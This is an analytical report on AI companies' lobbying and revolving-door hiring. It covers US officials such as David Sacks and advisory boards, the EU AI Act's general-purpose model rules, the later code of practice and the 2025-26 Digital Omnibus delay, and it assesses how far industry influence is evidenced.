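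Critics also questioned how many days Sacks had worked. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) released in September, Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated that someone working every business day since the inauguration would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft said that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. Half of a normal working year is about 125 days, just under the limit. But any day with more than trivial government work counts, so he could have exceeded the limit if he regularly handled White House business from California. Only a list of the days he worked would show whether he did. In *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), the Revolving Door Project complains that he stayed "well over 130 days after his appointment", but this doesn't show that he exceeded the limit, which applies to days worked, not days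 elapsed.

Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had run out, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with Michael Kratsios. This may have been a smaller change than it appeared, since Warren had addressed a letter to him as the council's chair a year earlier. In October, Trump gave the White House AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

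Sacks's job was to influence policy, and nobody disputes that he did. The Revolving Door Project credits him with co-writing the AI Action Plan, writing the December 2025 order against state AI laws and negotiating a sale of 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. It is harder to tell whether his investments affected his advice. A career in venture capital tends to give a person both a portfolio of technology companies and a dislike of regulating them, so he might have given the same advice if he had sold everything. His portfolio also gives little reason to expect favours for frontier developers in particular. Replit, one of Craft's investments, makes coding tools, and such companies buy models as well as compete with the developers that make them. If his investments did sway the Action Plan, its support for open models, which start-ups can use cheaply, is a more plausible example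 than anything OpenAI requested.

Trump's opponents have faced a similar charge. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022, had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Company influence is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and had no product on the market until 2023. The investor, the nonprofit and the company's founders may have shared the same worries about AI.

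### The rules for people who leave

Several federal laws limit what officials can do after they leave government:

- For life, they may not represent anyone before the government on a contract, lawsuit or other matter between specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially.
- For two years, the same ban covers matters of this kind that were under their responsibility in their last year, even if they did no work on them.
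- For one year, senior officials may not contact their old department to influence it on any official business. For cabinet members and the most senior White House staff, the ban lasts two years and covers top officials across the executive branch.
- For one year, officials who played certain key roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from the contractor.
- For up to two years, the Pentagon's most senior officers and civilians may not lobby the Defense Department or prepare other people's lobbying of it.

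Apart from the contracting rule, none of these laws stops a former official from taking a job at an AI company. The general bans cover contact with the government, so former officials can still advise colleagues on whom to call and which arguments will work. Former executive-branch officials can usually lobby Congress immediately. The lifetime ban applies only to matters between specific parties, so drafting a national AI strategy doesn't trigger it. Biden made appointees sign a pledge with longer limits, but Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

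People entering government face fewer restrictions, but they generally have to stay out of matters involving clients they represented in the past year. Senator Warren's office noted in a letter that Trump had appointed or nominated at least 21 former lobbyists to senior posts, and raised the concern that some might be helping old clients anyway.

Senior officials who file public financial reports must tell their agency's ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for an outside job, and then stand aside from matters affecting that employer. These notices would show when a company first made an approach, but agencies don't routinely publish them.

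### From the Army and the Biden administration to AI companies

Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. The law permits the move, provided Driscoll had no disqualifying role in a large OpenAI contract. He can't lobby the Army for one year, and the Pentagon rule should bar him for two years from lobbying anyone in the Defense Department or helping OpenAI prepare to do so. But he could approach members of Congress about the defence budget from his first day, and he can explain to OpenAI's staff how the Army decides what to buy.

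The army under Driscoll already had links with OpenAI. In June 2025 it made Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in the reserves, along with executives from Meta and Palantir. The gap of only two months raises the question of whether Driscoll and OpenAI began talking while he was still in office. His notice to the ethics office, if he had to file one, would show whether they did. Without it, the dates justify asking about his last decisions on AI contracts but are not evidence that any of them favoured OpenAI.

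Companies may also be hiring former Biden officials to help them get government work. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Her job is mainly to win and manage that work, and success at it wouldn't necessarily change national AI strategy.

The Daily Beast names two people at Anthropic whose government jobs had been closer to strategy. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly was a White House economic adviser. Kelly also ran the AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. If she worked substantially on Anthropic's agreement, the lifetime ban would presumably stop her from representing the company on it, but it would not stop her from arguing for government testing in general after her one-year restriction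 ended.

Chhabra's case shows how hard it is to tell who influenced whom. Anthropic favours tight controls on chip exports, as the Biden administration did. As with Ball and OpenAI, Chhabra and Anthropic may already have agreed, and Chhabra may since have shaped Anthropic's position more than Anthropic has shaped the government's. Chhabra's experience in the Biden White House didn't prevent the current administration from rescinding Biden's chip export rule.

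Anthropic also recruited from the first Trump administration, adding Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff, to its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

### Two advisory bodies

Company executives can also advise the government without leaving their jobs. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises more broadly, on all areas of science and technology. The White House announced new PCAST members in March 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to The Daily Signal.

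| | Homeland Security board, 2024 | PCAST, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 22 | 13 |
| From industry | 13 company executives (59%), 10 of them from technology companies (45%) | 12 executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments (92%) |
| Frontier developers represented | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Meta, among others |
| Other members | Civil rights groups, researchers, a governor, a mayor, the president's science adviser | One |

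The percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The Revolving Door Project's PCAST figure counts anyone with a significant stake in AI, while the figures for the earlier board count people by employer. Even so, the difference is large. The Homeland Security board had at least four members from civil rights and other public interest groups who could object at meetings. The law on federal advisory committees requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and a council with 12 of 13 members invested in AI is hard to reconcile with that requirement on AI questions.

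In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published the board's main document, a voluntary framework written with the board's advice. It set out what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe, and recommended that developers check their models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would do such testing, so the framework partly recorded what the companies said they were already doing. No binding policy can be traced to the board. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

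PCAST exists to write reports and recommendations for the president. In its July 2026 profile of Sacks, the Revolving Door Project lists several policies that he worked on as czar and none that came from the council as a whole. The group criticizes the council over access, and in a passage quoted by Common Dreams calls it a "vessel" through which Andreessen can lobby the president's circle without hiring lobbyists.

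The best candidate for such influence is an episode from May 2026. According to the Revolving Door Project, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an executive order that would have regulated frontier models, and Trump later brought it back with weaker requirements. Zuckerberg and Sacks were on the council by then, but they may not have needed their seats to reach Trump. Musk apparently reached him too, and the watchdog's profile of Musk mentions no seat.

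### Applying the five checks

Access was unequal in both administrations, and much more so in 2026. Some of it did not depend on formal seats. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida club, helping to choose staff. Two former partners at his firm took government posts, Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI and Scott Kupor as head of the federal personnel office. The comparison is incomplete for staff leaving government, because nobody has produced a matching list of officials who joined unions or consumer groups.

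Most of the companies put their positions in writing in their 2025 filings on the Action Plan. For the May 2026 order, the public has only second-hand accounts of what the three men asked for.

Policy did move in the direction that many of these people favoured. But the Action Plan and the order on state AI laws both came out months before Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Huang joined PCAST, so their seats can't have caused either. Trump's closeness to technology executives more likely explains both the policies and the appointments. Only the softening of the May order came afterwards, and it is the only case here in which named people are known to have lobbied between a stronger version and a weaker one.

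Several other things could explain that change, including objections from other officials and Trump's own dislike of regulation. The Revolving Door Project reports that one former White House official claimed Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist can veto any AI proposal. The claim is evidence of the firm's reputation, but if the veto were that complete, the order would probably not have come back in any form.

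The companies' policy defeats don't follow the pattern of their hiring. OpenAI employs more former Biden officials than any other company on the watchdog's list, as well as the main drafter of Trump's Action Plan, but it still hasn't obtained a federal law overriding state AI laws. Anthropic came under export controls four months after Liddell joined its board. The Revolving Door Project suspects that companies are hiring Biden's former staff mainly to gain influence with a future Democratic administration. If so, most of the effect can't have appeared yet, and the officials to watch will be any who return to government and handle matters involving their former employers.

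## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is easier to study than the US Action Plan because it is binding law and several of its drafts are public. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, each wrote their own version. The three institutions then settled the text in closed meetings called trilogues. One of their hardest disputes was over general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. During the negotiations, politicians and lobbyists often called the more powerful ones "foundation models".

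### What the EU publishes

The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) calls the EU's lobbying register, the Transparency Register, mandatory, but lobbyists need to register only before certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner. Registered companies estimate their yearly lobbying costs and staff time, and list the laws they are trying to influence. They report costs in ranges, so a company that spends €3 million looks the same as one that spends €3.4 million. The estimates cover a whole financial year and every subject, which makes them much less useful than the quarterly American figures for tracking lobbying on one law.

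The agreement also exempts answers to "direct and specific requests" from officials for facts or expertise. A company that officials consult can therefore leave fewer records than one that has to approach them.

More EU officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists over time. Commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of Commission departments have had to do so since December 2014, according to EUbusiness. In Parliament, a 2019 rule covered only committee chairs, rapporteurs (the members who lead on a law) and shadow rapporteurs (their counterparts from other parties), according to Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on methodology and disclaimer* (2024). The European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* announced that the duty would apply to all members from 1 November 2023.

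Since January 2025, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has required all European Commission managers, down to heads of unit, to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish minutes within two weeks. A companion decision requires minutes from commissioners too. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, estimates that this raised the number of officials who publish meetings from about 400 to 1,500. The European Parliament's managers have had to declare their meetings since September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025).

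Most of these disclosure rules came too late for the AI Act. Parliament extended its rule about five weeks before the final deal in December 2023, and the Commission didn't have to publish minutes until a year after the deal. For earlier meetings, researchers have to request documents under the EU's access law. Verheecke (2024), in *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, used such a request to obtain records of a Commission official's meeting with the French developer Mistral. The public can't use this law to make individual members of parliament describe their meetings.

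The largest gap is in the Council. National governments negotiate there through permanent representations, in effect their embassies to the EU. The 2021 agreement lets each government decide whether to apply the register's rules to its representation. Civil Society Europe's *analysis of the transparency of the Member States Permanent Representations* (2025) found that only 10 of the 27 had a list of their ambassadors' meetings that included any from the previous six months. Even a complete list would omit lobbying of ministers in Paris or Berlin, where some of the most important lobbying on the AI Act took place.

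### How the rules changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It would have banned a few, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. The rules for general-purpose models then went through several versions.

| Date | Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None specific to these models |
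| Late 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk requirements, with the details left for later |
| March 2023 | Proposals from Parliament's two rapporteurs | External audits, checks for bias, documentation of remaining risks |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for foundation models, including risk assessment and a summary of copyrighted training data |
| November 2023 | Joint paper from France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
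| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation and copyright duties for all; testing and risk reduction for the most powerful |

In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the rapporteurs' proposals would have made OpenAI submit to outside audits of GPT-4's performance, predictability and safety. By June, Parliament had moved to lighter duties. The November paper from Germany, France and Italy went much further in easing the rules, calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign a code but would have to follow it once they had. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' position.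 The Commission proposed a compromise, and the institutions reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

The deal was much closer to Parliament's approach than to the November paper, because it kept binding duties. Under the Act as adopted, before the later Digital Omnibus, every developer of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
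- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

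These duties are hard to reconcile with the statement by three lobbying watchdogs, published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), that companies' influence meant general-purpose AI "was largely exempted from the rules". The claim was more defensible when the watchdogs made it than it is now. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) noted in a separate article that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold for the stricter duties. A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, and by March 2025 Fortune wrote that the threshold probably covered many of the most powerful ones.

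### What the American companies asked for

OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) requested documents from the Commission and made the paper public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The paper is useful evidence because it is early and proposes exact wording.

One draft of the Act would have exempted developers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if they banned high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward developers for not checking for misuse. It suggested exempting those that banned high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. It also wanted to drop a clause that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. Its other requests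 were to allow safety updates without a new official assessment and to exempt tools that only help someone draft a job description or an exam question.

Parliament's June 2023 text did not contain the clause on human-like writing. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, thought a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions closely matched what OpenAI wanted. Parliament's text was only an opening position for the trilogues, though Perrigo's article treats it as the final law.

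Two facts weaken the case for crediting OpenAI's paper with the clause's removal. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, but Parliament dropped the clause. In March 2023, six months after the paper, Parliament's rapporteurs were still proposing to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex text without human oversight. If they had read OpenAI's argument, it hadn't persuaded them. OpenAI may have been more persuasive in person that spring, when it met members of parliament several times. But conservative members such as Axel Voss also objected that the rule would cover many harmless activities, and ChatGPT's popularity had made that objection much stronger.

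The other companies' requests are public mainly because the Swedish government released documents to Corporate Europe Observatory, which used them in *Byte by byte* (2023). The table compares some of these requests, and OpenAI's, with the Act.

| Request | Who asked | What the Act contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI | Separate duties instead |
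| Leave out tools that only assist with hiring or exams | OpenAI | An exemption for many systems that don't materially influence decisions |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | No requirement for outside experts to test models |
| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | Documentation of energy use |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
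| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video | Microsoft | Rules that also cover chatbots and AI-generated text |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google | Stricter duties for models with systemic risk |

The companies did well on the rules about who checks their models and badly on those about copyright and transparency. The US government may have contributed to their success on testing, since it also sent EU policymakers suggested edits in August 2023, including one that would have loosened the independence requirement for experts.

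Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the layout that the negotiators used. Three columns contained the institutions' versions of the text, and a fourth, headed "Meta's suggestion", contained the company's. Few charities could afford to produce such a document. It would also be well suited to testing influence, because a researcher could compare the fourth column with the final law line by line and check whether anyone else had asked for the same changes.

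Corporate Europe Observatory also argues that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues. On 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for very capable models, Microsoft sent governments a paper asking them to regulate only the most capable models. The timing is suspicious, but Google had made a similar request in early September, so Microsoft could have reached this position without a leak.

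### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

France proposed articles on general-purpose systems in June 2022, when it held the Council's rotating presidency, but in November 2023 it was leading the opposition to binding rules for foundation models. Part of the reason is probably Mistral, a French AI company founded in spring 2023.

Cédric O, Mistral's co-founding adviser and main lobbyist, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. While in office he had said that Europe needed more AI regulation, even if that meant having different rules from America's. As Mistral's adviser he called the planned rules for foundation models "counterproductive" and helped organise an open letter against them from 150 European companies. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside people from Google and Meta.

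According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies. The group also says his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. It doesn't report any finding that O broke the restrictions. Depending on their wording, the restrictions may have left him free to lobby the Commission or advise Mensch on what to tell the French government.

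Mistral had only 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act within about two months of the company's creation. They also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company and attended the dinner, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. This is direct testimony about influence, but Polu was describing his own success, and his account doesn't establish that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

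In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves. The three governments took the same position in their joint paper, writing that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" (quoted in TechInformed).

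The matching argument is weak evidence, because Microsoft and OpenAI had also been making it, and the Commission's own approach in 2021 was to regulate uses. The change in the French position is better evidence. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that followed the talks, wrote that the three governments had acted under pressure from their domestic AI companies. But a French government that wanted a national rival to OpenAI might have opposed the rules as soon as Mistral existed, whether or not anyone from Mistral asked. Dür would call that structural power. Testimony from French officials about what they thought before and after the dinner would help separate the two explanations.

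The final deal suited the European start-ups better than it did the American companies. The strictest duties applied to models larger than any of Mistral's, and the open-source exemption helped Mistral, which gave some of its models away. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. A simpler explanation is that both companies wanted lighter rules for their own reasons.

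### The 66% and 86% figures

The best-known figures on AI Act lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which found that 66% of the AI meetings that members of the European Parliament recorded in 2023 were with industry, as were 86% of senior Commission officials' AI meetings. The group campaigns as well as doing research. Its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* compares large technology companies to tobacco companies and calls for an end to their lobbying for private interests.

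| AI meetings recorded in 2023 | Members of parliament | Senior Commission officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 277 | 97 |
| Companies and trade associations | 185 | 84 |
| Civil society | About 28 | 12 |
| Academics and research institutes | Not given | 1 |

For Parliament, the group used data that the transparency project Parltrack had copied from Parliament's website on 12 October 2023. The group counted a meeting if the title or the related-subject field mentioned AI in any language. It used public information to sort the lobbyists into academia, civil society, industry, public bodies and trade associations, and left the category blank if it found none.

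This method is sensible, but it counts meetings about AI in general, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory's press release described the parliamentary ones as meetings "on the AI Act". It would include a meeting about AI research funding but miss one labelled "digital policy" that dealt entirely with the Act. The data also predate the rule that made every member publish their meetings. Most members could still choose whether to publish, and if those who volunteered met charities more often than the others did, the real share for industry was higher than 66%.

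In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory put the industry share of senior Commission officials' AI meetings in 2023 at 78%, down from 84 of 97 meetings in the first count, and did not explain the change. Meetings late in the year might account for it. If officials held another 30 AI meetings after the first count, half of them with industry, the share would fall to (84 + 15) / (97 + 30), or 78%.

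Companies dominate lobbying in Brussels on most subjects, so both figures need a comparison. In 2025, companies and trade associations accounted for 69% of all meetings with commissioners' personal staff, and non-governmental organisations for 16%, according to The Good Lobby (2026). Non-governmental organisations had a 22% share during the previous Commission, which proposed and negotiated the AI Act. Civil society's 12% of AI meetings in 2023 was therefore low even for Brussels, while the 66% in Parliament looks fairly ordinary.

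The dates of the meetings are more informative than the percentages. Members of the European Parliament recorded 67 AI meetings in March 2023, when the rapporteurs proposed strict rules for general-purpose models, and Commission meetings peaked in June and July, after Parliament had agreed its position. Lobbyists were evidently following the decisions closely. Neither count includes meetings with national governments, so both omit Macron's dinner and Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings in Germany.

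### The code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. Others have the same legal duties but have to show compliance in some other way.

According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German watchdog LobbyControl, participants from other organisations describe much poorer access. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where others voted on them, and could not unmute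 themselves in meetings. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept because developers had separate workshops. The Commission had a reasonable case for holding them, since developers would have to carry out the code, and Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. But the Commission could have published the minutes. Sources told the two watchdogs that participants outside the workshops were promised the minutes but never received them.

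To test the claim that industry weakened the code, it helps to follow particular provisions through to the final text of July 2025.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not a risk that every signatory must assess, but one to consider when identifying systemic risks |
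| Copyright in datasets bought or taken from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No such measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards against infringing output, and terms that ban infringing uses |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of influence in this case. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask governments to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. The request was specific and in writing, and drafts were published both before and after it. The identical wording also suggests that the two companies coordinated or both copied from a trade association.

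Even this change has another possible explanation. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants, so a drafter could honestly conclude that discrimination didn't meet the definition. Several current and former members of parliament who had negotiated the Act disagreed. In a letter that Fortune published, they wrote that the law required the most important developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and called the change "dangerous, undemocratic".

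The code's treatment of disinformation changed in a similar way. The first draft named it as a systemic risk, the second referred more broadly to large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values, and the third made it optional to consider risks to democratic processes. Marietje Schaake, a former member of parliament and one of the experts drafting the code, told Fortune that they looked forward to working with all sides on the final version.

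The final code partly addressed the critics' concerns. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other systemic risks and consider examples that include threats to non-discrimination and to democratic processes. That is weaker than the second draft but firmer than the third. The code also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, which Microsoft had wanted to keep out of the Act in 2023.

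The results on copyright are also mixed. The companies had complained that checking other people's datasets would reverse the burden of proof, and the drafters narrowed that measure and then removed it. The provision on infringing output became stronger again after the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their report before the final text, so they could describe only the weakening. Their claim holds fully for datasets, partly for discrimination and not for output.

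Pressure came from the US government as well as companies. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission against the code in the spring of 2025, and Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris that February. The Commission had also made competitiveness a priority and promised that the code would add no burden. Developers had leverage that charities lacked, because the code was voluntary and it would have been embarrassing if no large developer had signed it.

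By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### The five checks

Access was clearly unequal in meetings on the Act and in the drafting of the code. The companies' positions are also well documented, but mostly because campaigners and journalists obtained papers that nobody had to publish.

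Whether the rules moved in the companies' favour depends on which draft they are compared with. The final Act was much better for the companies than the rapporteurs' proposals of March 2023, since it left out the automatic high-risk label and compulsory outside audits. But it was worse for them than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models. A researcher who uses the strictest draft as the baseline will always find that the companies gained.

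The companies probably made the Act somewhat weaker than it would have been without their lobbying. Outside testing might well have survived. The November revolt by France, Germany and Italy probably forced Parliament to give something up in the final bargain, and the French and German governments probably would not have fought so hard without Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A rule that treated every chatbot as high-risk would probably have failed even without the lobbying, because it fitted badly with a law about uses and had opponents in Parliament.

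Corporate Europe Observatory makes a much larger claim, that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies "successfully captured the policy-making process". On Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be weak capture at most, unless the public would be better off with no rules for these models, which the group plainly doesn't believe.

The companies lost on substantial points. Google failed to stop the special tier for the most capable models, and neither Google nor Microsoft got the copyright duties removed. The two companies also disagreed about the tier. In October 2023 Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, while Google asked negotiators to reject a separate tier for them. In 2025 Google signed the code of practice despite its objections. Meta did not sign, but its models remain subject to the Act.

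## The EU Digital Omnibus, the AI standards committee and staff movements

The AI Act's longest list of duties covers high-risk systems, and the first of these were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

### What the Omnibus changed

The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law). The Commission published it on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk systems would start after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were ready, or on a final date if that took too long. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates.

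| High-risk systems | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after standards or guidance are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after standards or guidance are ready, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

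The AI part of the package moved quickly because the original deadline was close. Parliament agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiating with the Council the same day (Jacques Delors Centre, *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*). They reached a deal on 7 May (White & Case, *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, 2026). The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties would have started (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Negotiations on the data protection part hadn't begun when the AI part was nearly finished.

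The final law also adds a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Members of parliament approved the law in June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced.

### Matching lobbying papers to the proposal

In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's text with what technology companies had asked for. Their analysis, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), prints the requests beside the proposed wording so readers can check the matches. According to The Good Lobby's summary, *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of eight major changes were close to the positions of large technology companies and their associations. Three of the eight concern the AI Act.

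The delay matches industry requests well. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk duties "until at least 12 months after relevant harmonised standards are published". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a similar request for the Act in general. The Commission adopted the unusual part of the idea by making the start of a law depend on the progress of standards, but it gave companies the full 12 months only for AI in products.

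The second match is even closer. Under the original Act, a company that decided its system wasn't high-risk, despite its use in a high-risk field, had to enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed deleting this duty, set out in Article 49(2). Dot Europe, another association, had asked for exactly this change. DigitalEurope had asked for much more, an end to all mandatory registration and to the databases, which the Commission didn't propose.

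The third change concerns sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary. Google and another trade association wanted the permission extended to all AI systems and to general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal does contain an extension, but it comes in a later paragraph than the sentence Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote, which covers only high-risk systems. Their heading, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", is also broader than the provision, which is limited to bias. The final deal extended the permission beyond high-risk systems but only where "strictly necessary", according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The companies therefore got the wider scope, but the deal dropped the Commission's looser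 test of "necessary".

One of the data protection matches is much weaker. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse a person's request for their own data if the person was abusing the right. Google had asked the German government for an exemption where answering would take "disproportionate effort". Both changes would let companies refuse more requests, but on different grounds, since even an honest request can be very hard to answer. The German government had itself lobbied for the Commission's change. The two groups say that large technology companies were behind Germany's proposals, but Google's paper doesn't establish this, because Google was requesting a different exemption.

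The figure of seven out of eight is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the researchers started with changes the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that wanted them. Almost any proposal to loosen technology rules will have some supporter in the industry. Calculating a success rate would require counting every request in the companies' papers, including those that failed. Meta, for example, asked for a pause in the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act, but the delay to the high-risk rules left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

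Many of the requests in the analysis come from comments that companies and associations submitted through the Commission's public feedback page, where anyone could comment. This complicates The Good Lobby's suggestion that industry filled a gap left by skipped consultations. The comments are still good evidence of what the companies wanted beforehand.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited those named to respond. According to the centre's *EU*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Dot Europe did not reply, and CCIA declined to comment. The lack of replies doesn't strengthen the matches as evidence. DigitalEurope and eight other companies and associations rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but the centre lists those rejections under a second report, about a planned law on addictive design.

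### Why the Commission changed course

In July 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause in the AI Act, but four months later the Commission proposed one. This reversal is better evidence of outside pressure than the matching text, because the Commission's earlier position is clear, but the pressure came from several sources.

The US government wanted looser European rules, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves attribute the delay to a year-long joint campaign by the Trump administration and the companies. The companies' influence is hard to separate from the government's. The administration may have acted because the companies asked it to, in which case its pressure was one of their lobbying methods, or because it disliked foreign regulation of American firms anyway.

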